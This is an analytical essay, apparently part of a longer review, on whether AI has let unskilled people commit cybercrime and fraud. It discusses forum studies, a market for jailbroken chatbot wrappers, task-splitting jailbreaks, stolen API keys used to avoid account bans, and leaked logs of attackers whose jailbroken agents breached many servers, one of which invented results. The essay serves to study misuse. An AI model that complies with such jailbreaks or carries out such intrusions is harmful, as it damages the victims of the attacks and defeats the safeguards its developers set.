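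The more drastic future is the "stand-alone complex", a term from the Japanese animated series Ghost in the Shell. In it, AI agents take over much of the work that crime as a service now divides among specialists, and one person can buy a "crime gang in a box" and run it alone. Hughes and colleagues do not expect even this to remove people entirely, because improvised tools break and the police respond. The owners of these boxes would also compete with each other for the same infected computers and customers.

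The researchers extended their data to 10 July 2026 to see what had changed that year. This brought the total since November 2022 to 175,290 threads, and they closely read a new sample of 575. From January, many forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for vibe coding, as legitimate programmers were also doing. They mostly used it for ordinary programming that their illegal businesses needed. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without expertise.

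But people also commonly complained that they had finished a piece of software with AI's help and could not make money from it, which suggests that something had changed. Hughes and colleagues don't report how skilled these people were beforehand. If some were beginners, writing the program no longer stopped them. They still had to find customers, and AI coding had become so common that it gave nobody an advantage.

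This looks more like vibercrime than the stand-alone complex. Agents mainly did dull administration and ran bots. The closest thing to an automated gang was a group of people who already managed large networks of fake accounts and websites for small amounts of advertising money. They had been automating since before ChatGPT. Nobody seemed to be selling AI services that would set up servers or run a booter. Hughes and colleagues had expected to find some by then, because forum members have usually turned useful new methods into guides and services for sale.

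According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the study passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, before the researchers had finished collecting the 2026 data. The university told industry "don't panic yet".

Capable newcomers might still arrive for a reason unrelated to jailbreaks. From mid-2025, forum members increasingly worried about losing programming work to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime, which would raise average skill, contrary to the first prediction. They do not claim to have observed this yet.

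### Who was discussing AI?

Dupont and colleagues studied fewer conversations over a shorter period, from 1 January to 31 July 2025. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors cybercrime forums, whose search tool returned 12,707 threads on AI and its malicious uses. They kept 163 conversations, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Contributors averaged fewer than 1.4 messages each, and at least 1,058 of them (64%) must have posted only once.

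The researchers rated the technical level of each conversation:

- 39.9% were low, with no sign of knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use.
- 28.2% were medium, with participants who could discuss the strengths and failings of AI tools and suggest fixes.
- 31.9% were high, with participants who seemed able to design and build new tools.

Expert conversations could be common even if AI mainly attracted novices, because a single expert can raise the level of a thread full of beginners. Dupont and colleagues warn that they rated threads, not people. Their sample also leans towards skilled offenders. About 45% of the threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. HackForums, which the researchers give as an example of a beginners' platform, is not among the 21 forums they studied.

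They also excluded discussions, mostly from low-level hacking forums, of using AI to make pornography or sexual images of people without their consent. They recognised the harm these images cause, but considered them peripheral to how innovation spreads among cybercriminals. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, but it removes the misusers who need the least skill, so the study can't show whether this easy form of misuse has attracted many people.

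Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded, and discussion of specific criminal AI tools made up 16.4%. Some members explained the general principles of jailbreaking, while others posted ready-to-paste prompts or shared academic papers on new methods.

Members' worries made up another 17.6%. Half of these were doubts about how well AI worked, including complaints about unreliable code and models that could not handle complex tasks. Others thought AI-written posts were lowering the quality of the forums, or feared that AI companies were passing information to the police. A few rejected AI outright as a crutch for people without talent.

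Experts have a reason to belittle a tool that might make their skills less valuable. One forum member insisted that good malware still required advanced knowledge, then admitted to probably defending their own job. Another, who had some experience and found that AI saved a lot of time, was frightened by what a beginner might do with it. Novices wanted AI to work, so their complaints in CrimeBB are better evidence than experts' dismissals that it had not helped them much.

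### Renting out a jailbreak

When a jailbreak lasts only a few days, some people will pay others to keep finding new ones. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised in 2023 for writing malicious software, was an early product for such customers. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, began restricting it when customers tried to make ransomware and phishing scams.

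WormGPT closed that August, but other sellers took over the name. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the market by the security company Rapid7, found that the later versions share no code with the original. Many are wrappers, which are websites or chatbots that add a jailbreak to the customer's request and pass it to another company's model. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two such tools, which the security company Cato Networks traced to commercial models from xAI and Mistral.

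A wrapper lets one person's jailbreak serve any number of customers. *Malla* (2024), an early study by Lin and colleagues, examined the market in 2023. The 212 services it covered relied on only eight underlying AI services, according to Hughes and colleagues. Lin and colleagues gained access to some of the 212 and had them produce malicious code, phishing e-mails and fake websites. The results were mostly not very effective, according to the summary in *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, and the services cost far less than traditional malicious software. Even so, one of them took in more than $28,000 in two months.

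Kriminal, the subscription chatbot that resells Grok, is a recent example. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that it is a jailbreak wrapped around other companies' models, which its operators had denied to other criminals. The site's code named the companies whose models it used and linked to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when asked, but this is weaker evidence because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. Paid plans ran from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800.

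ThreatDown argues that this gives people of any skill level access to the most advanced AI. Customers don't need to find a jailbreak, and the top plan includes agents for tasks such as tracing money and writing code that exploits security flaws. But Kriminal's operators claimed on its home page to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. They may have invented both figures. If the figures are roughly right, most customers barely used the service, like the members of StressSquadZ who never launched an attack.

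Advertisements for new uncensored AI services kept appearing during 2026. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) covers one that the security company Trellix had found, and Paubox gives its price as $8 a month after 50 free questions. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on another, Luciferus, which was available by subscription. These advertisements don't show how many people buy the services.

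Trim, the Russian-speaking seller who built a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models, shows how someone becomes a supplier. Maor (2026) reports in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* that Trim joined a Russian-language forum in March 2026, claiming long experience, and gave away a detailed jailbreaking tutorial to earn trust. Maor dates this to 13 March, while Mascellino gives 31 March. On 21 June, Trim returned with a finished product that combined AI models with 14 ordinary security-scanning tools. It supposedly checked a website for weaknesses and wrote a report in under ten minutes.

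A customer of Trim's would not need to know how to run the scanning tools, but would still have to find a way to profit from the report. It is also unclear whether Trim had any paying customers. The June post offered free access to the first 50 testers and invited partners to help make money from the tool. Maor, who works for Cato Networks, sees Trim as an early example of a broader trend, but one seller is not enough evidence to establish that.

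Trim fits the prediction that some skilled people would become suppliers, but many other sellers seem to have little skill. When the people behind one much-publicised criminal chatbot left the market, they wrote that it was simply an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. Such sellers mostly offer convenience and a memorable name. Nobody has surveyed sellers to find out how many are like this.

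### Stolen accounts and cheated buyers

Some sellers offer cheap access to ordinary AI products instead. Dupont and colleagues found one advertisement offering a Google account with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80. Others sell API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense, and Trim recommended a reseller who charged $4 for one. Rapid7 says free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market. The buyer saves money and conceals their identity, but these products keep their usual safeguards, so the buyer still needs a jailbreak for anything the model refuses.

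The most expensive accounts are those with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give approved users more freedom to do security work. The security company ReliaQuest watched a forum discussion in which a member called these accounts the only stable option, because even the smartest model was useless to criminals who could not get past its restrictions. Another member offered such accounts at $140, then raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Asking prices are weak evidence, and the offer may have been a fraud. But if experienced buyers will pay hundreds of dollars for an account that needs no jailbreak, when a jailbroken chatbot costs around $10 a month, they presumably have a low opinion of the chatbot.

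Cheating by sellers is evidently common, though no one seems to have measured how often it happens. Of the 27 criminal AI products discussed in Dupont and colleagues' sample, 21 came up only once or twice, and some vanished within months. Forum members dismissed several of the others as scams. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, a follow-up to research from November 2023, found only three new criminal chatbots in a year, and the link to one did not work. Hughes and colleagues noticed more obvious swindles in 2026, generally by people who pretended to resell access to Claude.

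Beginners are easy to scam because they can't tell a useful tool from a useless one. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos describes scammers who prey on would-be scammers, particularly those who rely on other people's scripts. The same article quotes Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point, who thinks such chatbots make it easier to get into cybercrime: "You don't need to be a professional now." Both can be right if some tools work but novices struggle to tell them from the fakes. Cheated buyers can't easily go to the police, although some forums have moderators who hear complaints and can order refunds.

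Even a seller who delivers can be dangerous to the buyer. Poison Claude, a service that the security company Okta investigated, charges 5% to 15% of the official price by pooling accounts that have free credit. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* explains that the service's operator can read everything customers type. A criminal who uses it therefore gives a stranger a written record of their plans. Bad purchases and worries like this are what Dupont and colleagues call change retardants. They probably discourage novices more than experts, who can test a product or do without it.

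Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that had consolidated by the end of 2025 around long-lasting sellers of jailbroken access. Rapid7 stresses how many services are short-lived or deceptive. The two accounts are compatible if a few lasting sellers operate among many short-lived brands, but both companies sell protection against cybercrime and benefit when it looks well organised.

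### The people forums miss

CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone, so Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations. Some discussion may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Dupont and colleagues did reach closed forums, but skilled members may keep their best methods to themselves. Some contributors were also probably security analysts pretending to be criminals.

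The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, which searches encrypted channels as well as forums, gives a very different impression. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that Flashpoint found mentions of criminal AI tools in more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026. Flashpoint also found that much of the tooling had moved out of public view. Hughes and colleagues' sorting software never found more than 100 threads in a month within its AI topics, although it left many AI threads unsorted. Neither figure is a count of people, and the two are hardly comparable, because a thread can contain hundreds of posts and a count of mentions would include every copy of a repeated advertisement.

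Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may never appear on a forum either. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how models without the usual refusals are used in cybercrime, identified more than 11,000 such models, including one with over 19 million installs. Most of those installs probably have nothing to do with crime, but they show how many people could get such a model without asking a forum for help. ThreatDown likewise concludes that malicious use of AI is moving offline.

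The novices who gained most from AI may no longer need forums, because someone who gets every answer from a chatbot doesn't have to ask strangers who mock beginners. Forum members complained of falling traffic and an ageing, less active membership, and some blamed Google's AI summaries. But forums had been declining since the mid-2010s, long before people could ask a chatbot instead.

A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret from thread counts alone, because people may post less when a method works or when it disappoints them. Discussion of writing web articles with AI peaked early and then fell, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was a sign of success, because people had less to ask once their methods worked. Discussion of Dark AI has also fallen since early 2024, which they interpret as disappointment. Members' posts support this distinction, since those producing articles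 described results and those trying Dark AI mostly described failures.

Hughes and colleagues' best answer is that success would have left traces. A novice with a reliable way of becoming capable could have won status by showing it off or made money by selling it, and forums are still large markets. This is a good argument about methods people want to sell, but it works less well for someone who used an agent to commit one profitable crime and saw no reason to tell anybody. Evidence about such people has to come from elsewhere, such as the logs that Cisco Talos has recovered from attackers' AI software.

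## Can unskilled people carry out serious attacks with AI?

Some can, at least against targets that haven't fixed an old weakness. In the autumn of 2026, a man who had trouble finding his own output files used a jailbroken agent to take over more than a thousand servers. Nobody knows how many other beginners tried something similar and failed. Researchers can count failures in experiments, but the tasks are small and artificial. Records of real attacks do show harm, though many exist only because an attacker carelessly left them behind.

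### Novices under test

"Script kiddie" is hackers' dismissive name for someone who attacks computers with programs other people wrote. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines how much such a person gains from code written by mid-2025 language models.

The researchers devised eight tasks that a beginner might realistically attempt and divided each into smaller steps, which experts checked for feasibility. They gave these steps to ten models, which rarely refused individual steps, although they recognised the danger in a separate evaluation. Most of the models produced complete, working code.

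This is task splitting, one of the plain-language jailbreaks, and it worked well. But the researchers had already done the splitting. Dividing a job into innocent-looking pieces requires knowing roughly how it is done, and a beginner who asks the model to plan the whole job reveals its purpose. The test therefore shows that the models' refusals were weak, but it is weaker evidence about whether a novice could have exploited that weakness alone.

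In the second part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two steps. They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

Che and colleagues also analysed each task as a separate small experiment and combined the eight results. They estimated that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. They attribute this to having only eight tasks, which is reasonable, but the evidence for uplift is still fairly weak.

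Getting one step further in the crime script is also different from finishing it. But the participants had to use the code themselves. An agent would have run and corrected it for them, so the study may understate what a beginner could do by the end of 2026.

"Novice" can mean quite different things in these experiments. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one skilled IT professional who was new to capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers compared this person's results using an AI agent with those of players in national contests who had no agent. They concluded that the agent gave structure and an overview, and that such tools may shorten part of the learning process.

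Biology has the same problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, while 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python did the coding and agent tasks. The study therefore gave the most practical tasks to people who already had technical skills.

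Laboratory biology also requires manual skill, which makes it a poor guide to hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a preregistered randomised trial with independent judges, run in a physical laboratory because good scores on written tests may not carry over to bench work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise expects problems where AI, people and equipment have to work together. An AI agent that attacks a computer can carry out the steps itself instead of relying on a person to do them.

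### What attackers' own logs show

AI coding tools record what their users type, and attackers sometimes leave these records on machines that investigators later examine. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on a large collection of these records. Its main conclusion is that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Beginners built malware that technically worked but did little, and they could hardly update or improve it. Experts built systems that broke into networks unattended, or that found previously unknown security flaws one after another.

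Jailbreaking ability cannot explain this difference, since most of the attackers got past the safeguards without any sophisticated method and differed in what they did afterwards.

One of the least skilled people wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks. Talos judged that this person had little understanding of programming but a clear idea of what they wanted. The model wrote the tool after the person posed as someone testing their own network. As the conversation went on, the model began to treat the requests as suspicious and refuse them, but it had already supplied the basic functions.

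The model's refusals came too late to prevent the tool from being built, but they made it harder to maintain. Booter operators spent most of their time on upkeep, and this person couldn't do it without the model's help, so they had to argue with it over every repair. They also seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already. Most beginners have no such resource, and a chatbot that writes code does not supply one.

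Another case shows how useful knowledge other than programming can be. An experienced bulk-mail operator wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked, and had AI build nearly all of the system. Sometimes the operator told it only to find out what had gone wrong. But the signature that mail providers use to check that a message is genuine failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began limiting the mail. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing faults it had introduced earlier.

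But this operator knew what believable figures look like. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, they found this implausible and told the AI to investigate. Someone new to bulk mail would probably have taken the report as good news. Talos rated the operator intermediate to advanced at running mail systems and novice to intermediate at software development, and thought AI had greatly extended what they could do. AI helped a person who lacked one ability but had most of the others, as the idea of crime scripts would predict.

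In a third case, a person who seemed to be a French speaker used AI to turn published security research into a system for collecting passwords and access keys. Talos again found that the person was better at running an operation than at writing software. The code contained wrong labels, duplicated sections and features that did not work as intended. Even so, the stolen files came from 54 of the 9,180 entries on the target list, which was long enough for a success rate below 1% to produce dozens of victims.

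A Brazilian Portuguese speaker achieved less with a similar amount of help. Over 64 sessions, the model ran more than 500 commands for this person, who repeatedly asked how to run the code it had written. In one attack, they tried around 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. Some evidence suggests that they were a junior security consultant and that at least some of their work was authorised.

The largest group of beginners may be seeking bug bounties, which many companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, rather than attacking anyone in the ordinary sense. Talos repeatedly found unskilled people asking AI to find a flaw, write the report and submit it. The reports are likely to be worth little, and their senders cannot answer follow-up questions. These people resemble the predicted crowd of newcomers looking for small gains, but companies lose time to them more than data or money.

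Nobody tested these people beforehand, so Talos's analysts inferred their skill from the same logs that showed what they had achieved. This weakens the conclusion about skill, because success itself would tend to make someone look competent. Questions about how to run a program are good independent evidence of inexperience, but clumsy code is weaker evidence when an AI model wrote it. The link between skill and success is probably real, given how much the mail operator's knowledge helped, but it may be weaker than it looks.

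### Fewer attackers or less skilled ones?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published a month later, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals, so one person can now sustain a campaign against many victims, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled operators.

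This argument combines two changes. AI can let an expert do the work of ten people, and it can let a beginner do the work of an expert. Both reduce the number of attackers an operation needs, but only the second is evidence that skill matters less. Most of Anthropic's cases that are relevant to skill look more like the first.

For example, one group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations and used AI to search around the clock for new flaws in security products. One part of this work yielded more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates studying computing. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Both were near the start of a hacking career, and AI let them do much more of what they were already learning to do.

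Anthropic also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. It counts them among "advanced threat actors", so they are not novices either, but very often they did not understand the network they had entered. They told an agent what they wanted and left it to find the data. One affiliate obtained sign-in credentials covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

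Here, AI replaced knowledge of each victim's particular systems. Even an experienced intruder would once have spent days exploring an unfamiliar network, and now doesn't need to. This could also help less experienced people, as long as they can get in.

The best candidate for a low-skilled attacker in the cases is a hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. This person, a French speaker working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. They used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and it worked on at least four websites. They took from a campaign-management platform about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic presents this as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into the kind of persistent threat that used to come from governments.

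Measuring uplift requires knowing what the hacktivist could do before using AI. They had a purpose-built scanner for finding exposed access keys and managed a set of AI sub-agents with separate jobs, which suggests they weren't a complete beginner. But AI may also have built the scanner.

The hacktivist also weakened a safeguard without a jailbreak, by running the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners, and the attacker had no account of their own to ban. Getting stolen keys takes more skill than pasting a jailbreak, or at least access to someone who sells them.

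### The man SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost

The clearest recorded case of a low-skilled person doing serious damage is that of a French-speaking man whom the security company SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. He left a server's home directory open to the internet, and it contained everything he had typed. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises SOCRadar's first findings, which covered nine days in November 2026. In that time he gave an agent 1,801 orders in plain language, and the agent wrote the programs, ran them and sent out the stolen data.

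His jailbreak worked automatically. The agent sent 5,779 requests to its underlying model, which refused only 41 of them (0.7%). This figure can't show how many requests the model would have refused without the jailbreak, since much of the work, such as sorting files, looked harmless.

The hacker targeted more than 50 organisations and collections of data, mostly banks, insurers and public bodies in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of them in depth. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four and carried out only reconnaissance on five. The hacker stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of more than a dozen Belgian municipalities. Ordinary precautions stopped him elsewhere. At one cryptocurrency exchange, more than 180 attack programs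 failed.

These figures, which make him look like a persistent amateur with a mixed record, leave out what SOCRadar found when it examined a second server. He had been active since 16 October. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that in about four weeks the agent had taken over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a tool companies use to look at their own databases. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) lists further victims, including a United Nations office in Kenya, a French local government body and a Brazilian state court.

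The second investigation also made it less clear how unskilled he was. SOCRadar had first described him as a low-skill user of an agent and jailbreak from a much more capable group, BlackHatSect0r. In the second account, it rated his skill low to moderate and treated BlackHatSect0r as one of his own brand names. If he borrowed the jailbreak, he is a good example of a skilled supplier enabling a weaker customer, but if he helped make it, his case is less surprising. Some of the evidence of incompetence is also weak, such as his misspelled French, since many good programmers spell badly.

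It is also unclear how much AI helped him. SOCRadar found no previously unknown flaws in the campaign, and other people had already published attack code for the flaws that let him into Metabase. Someone of moderate skill could have found that code and run it against a list of servers without AI. The agent's contribution was probably to adapt the code, run it thousands of times, install backdoors and sort what it found, so he did not need to understand the systems he broke into.

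The attacker had less success making money from all this access, as far as the records show. The agent delivered 7,647 emails demanding payment of a fake tax fine, and SOCRadar confirmed the capture of at least seven payment cards. He also meant to sell data, which could have earned far more without leaving a trace on the server. The agent invented results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only what other evidence supported. The attacker may not have been able to tell the invented results from the real ones.

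### Other attackers who left their files behind

Another attacker installed the agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, on a server he had broken into. The server's operator discovered his directory and passed it to the research group OALABS, according to it-daily's *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions. The logs recorded his prompts, the tools the agents used and any policy violations, according to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, so the researchers could separate his contribution from the agents'.

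The attacker contributed little to the breaches. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* quotes OALABS's finding that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude fill in the gaps, from looking for weaknesses to writing the code that exploited them. He got past most of the safeguards easily. Using an agent had not made him cautious, and TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the logs revealed who he was and that he lived in Addis Ababa.

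This is better evidence of low skill than anything about BabidiGhost, because it rests on how little direction the person gave over many sessions. But someone who knows exactly what to do can also give vague instructions out of laziness, and Talos found capable people writing vague instructions too.

Trend Micro found a third person's entire working environment exposed online in May 2026. This person combined an influence campaign with theft, and used jailbreaks and non-English requests to get past AI safeguards. The harm was modest, and Trend Micro concluded that AI increases the scale of an operation but doesn't guarantee much success.

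| Attacker | Evidence about skill | Getting past safeguards | Known harm | Mistakes | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabidiGhost | Plain-language orders; could not find his own output files; later rated low to moderate | Automatic jailbreak, with 41 refusals left in 5,779 requests | 1,093 servers taken over; data stolen from an insurer and public bodies | Left his orders and stolen data on an open server | Fraud and selling data, then notoriety |
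| Attacker in Addis Ababa | Vague instructions, with the agents doing most of the work | Got past most safeguards easily | At least 14 companies breached | Left over 1,000 sessions, which identified him | Stealing sensitive data |
| Trend Micro's lone operator | Worked alone, which says little about skill | Jailbreaks and non-English requests | 29 website administrator accounts, one company and one cryptocurrency wallet | Exposed the whole working environment | Influence and theft |

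Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports a larger case, in which one attacker seeking money compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The case shows how much one attacker can do with AI, but it is not evidence that a novice could do the same, because the attacker may have been highly skilled.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

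Talos supports the prediction that skilled people gain at least as much as novices, but an experiment by Che and colleagues, in which the weaker participants benefited most, seems to count somewhat against it. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the AI-written code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers.

That result compares weak novices with stronger ones, because the study had no experts. The design may also have contributed, since each task had a fixed number of steps and people who could already complete most of them had little room to improve. Chance could have played a part too. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, some of those at the bottom were having a bad day and would have done better the next time anyway.

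Unlike a test with a maximum score, real crime lets experts keep going after they succeed. They can begin another break-in or look for a flaw that nobody else has found. Talos saw experts using AI in this way, and their advantage over beginners seems to have grown in absolute terms. Beginners can still gain more relative to where they started, as they did in the crime-script calculation.

Two large campaigns allow a rough comparison. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) examines an operation that used Claude Code among other tools, scanned millions of targets and got into more than 900, about as many as the number of Metabase servers BabidiGhost took over. The Bissa operator then sorted the victims, checked the stolen data and concentrated on part of it. BabidiGhost's agent collected data in bulk, and he once asked it whether it had any cryptocurrency keys in memory.

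An agent may therefore help weak attackers break into badly maintained servers almost as well as more skilled attackers do. Experience still seems to help in choosing which victims are worth the trouble. The comparison covers only two people, and nobody knows what either of them earned.

### Why the forums look so different

The forum studies found hardly any novices whom AI had made capable, yet investigators keep finding individuals who fit that description, partly because some attackers exposed their own files. BabidiGhost, the attacker in Addis Ababa, the Bissa operator and Trend Micro's lone operator all did so, as did the attacker behind SHADOW-AETHER-040, Trend Micro's name for a campaign against Latin American governments and companies.

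Carelessness of this kind could easily make beginners look more common than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 900 skilled attackers and 100 beginners, and that one in 100 skilled attackers and one in five beginners leave their logs exposed. Investigators would find nine skilled attackers and 20 beginners, so beginners would make up 69% of the known cases despite being 10% of the attackers. The Bissa operator shows that attackers who seem skilled also leave servers open, but investigators still can't tell from the recovered logs what share of attackers are unskilled.

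Investigators choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A beginner who spent a weekend failing to break into anything would not appear in a threat report, but might well appear in a sample of forum threads if they complained there.

SOCRadar, Cisco, Trend Micro and Check Point all sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when attacks look easy and common. That is more reason to doubt their general conclusions than to doubt the logs, which include many details that make the attackers look foolish. News outlets want readers and tend to play up the contrast between an attacker's skill and the attack. In its first headline about one attacker, ThreatRoundup wrote that he "couldn't" hack. A week later, SOCRadar rated his skill low to moderate.

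When Anthropic publishes a case, it admits that criminals used its product but also advertises that it catches them. The company reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their stronger safeguards. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in saying so. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. Check Point notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025 because it included no technical traces they could look up. The newer publication does include some.

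The academics who study forums get attention when they contradict the security industry, though they don't sell security products themselves. Che and colleagues were introducing a new set of tests, and other researchers are more likely to be interested in a test that finds a problem. Neither incentive is a strong reason to reject the findings.

ZeroFox (2026) sells threat intelligence but argues that other security companies have exaggerated. In the third quarter of 2026, it found criminals buying jailbroken chatbots and stolen access to AI models in volume, but nobody offering a finished product that would carry out a ransomware attack by itself. This matches what the forum studies found for sale. Rapid7 also found in June that criminals mostly used AI to speed up routine work and had not embraced fully autonomous attacks as expected. Neither finding rules out a few people building such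 a system for their own use, as BabidiGhost did.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Agents improved during 2026, and the latest forum threads Hughes and colleagues read are from 10 July, three months before BabidiGhost's campaign began. If agents have only recently become good enough for weak attackers, forums might not show it yet. But the Mexican breaches were over by mid-February, so one person was already carrying out impressive attacks with AI while forum members complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A difference in skill is a likely reason.

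The two kinds of evidence also measure success differently. A forum member who tries a chatbot on one problem and gets broken code reports that AI doesn't work. BabidiGhost's agent took over 1,093 of the 19,979 Metabase servers it targeted, or about one in 18. The recorded bill for the model was around $27, less than three cents for each server taken over. At that price, an attacker can tolerate a failure rate that would make a person working by hand give up.

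But the agent succeeded in much the same way all 1,093 times, through flaws that other people had found and that the servers' owners could have fixed. So a low-skilled attacker with an agent may do enormous damage for a few weeks after a common flaw becomes public, then very little until the next one. Averages taken from forum discussions would mostly miss these bursts, and a case study written during one would make that level of damage look permanent.

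## Has AI changed who commits fraud and sexual image abuse?

If AI brings in new offenders anywhere, it should do so in fraud by message and in sexual image abuse, which means making or sharing sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Fraud by message is largely writing, so it is the fairest test of the prediction that growth is greatest where language was the main obstacle. Image abuse allows a similar test, because making the picture can be the whole offence. So far, most of the fraudsters known to use AI heavily were already committing fraud, and AI let them reach more people with fewer staff. Image abuse is more likely to have attracted newcomers, because someone who can make the picture with AI may need no other skill.

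### Why scammers tell implausible stories

Emails that offer a share of a Nigerian fortune are famously hard to believe. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) looked at a website that catalogues such emails and found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. The senders could just as easily have claimed to be in Switzerland. Herley argued that the implausible story helps them because of what happens after somebody replies.

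A scammer can send emails for almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and many people become suspicious before they send any money. A believable email would bring in more victims but also far more of these wasted conversations. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay.

Suppose that a share d of the people a scammer talks to will eventually pay. Each of them brings a net gain of G, and each of the others wastes C. The average profit per conversation is d × G − (1 − d) × C, which is above zero when

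d > C ÷ (G + C)

Suppose a scammer makes $2,000 from each person who pays and loses $20 worth of time on each person who doesn't. To break even, the scammer needs about 1% of the people who reply to pay (20 ÷ 2,020). If a chatbot handles each conversation for $0.20, that share falls to about 0.01%, which reduces the number of payers needed per 10,000 replies from about 99 to one.

Scammers have less reason to tell an absurd story when conversation takes little effort. They can tell a believable one, even if it means talking to sceptical people who will mostly drop out. This would affect victims first, since people who used to laugh at the emails would start getting messages they might fall for.

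Cheaper conversations could also help beginners who start with little money. Herley points out that a scammer with a small budget may use it up before finding a victim, even when the scam is profitable on average. If one person in 1,000 pays and each conversation costs $20, a beginner with $100 can afford five conversations and has a 0.5% chance of finding someone who pays. At $0.20 each, the beginner can afford 500 and has a 39% chance.

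But Herley counts someone as a real target only if the scammer can get the money out. A beginner with no safe way to receive stolen money has no real targets, so d is zero and the scam is unprofitable however low C falls. The lower threshold matters most to people who can already collect the money.

### How well do AI-written messages work?

The $0.20 conversation is useful to a scammer only if the chatbot is persuasive. Phishing experiments suggest that chatbots have become persuasive, at least at getting people to click on a link. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), found that people clicked on AI-written emails less often than on emails written by hand using a set of expert rules. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found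 no difference.

| Type of email | Clicked, 2023 | Clicked, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
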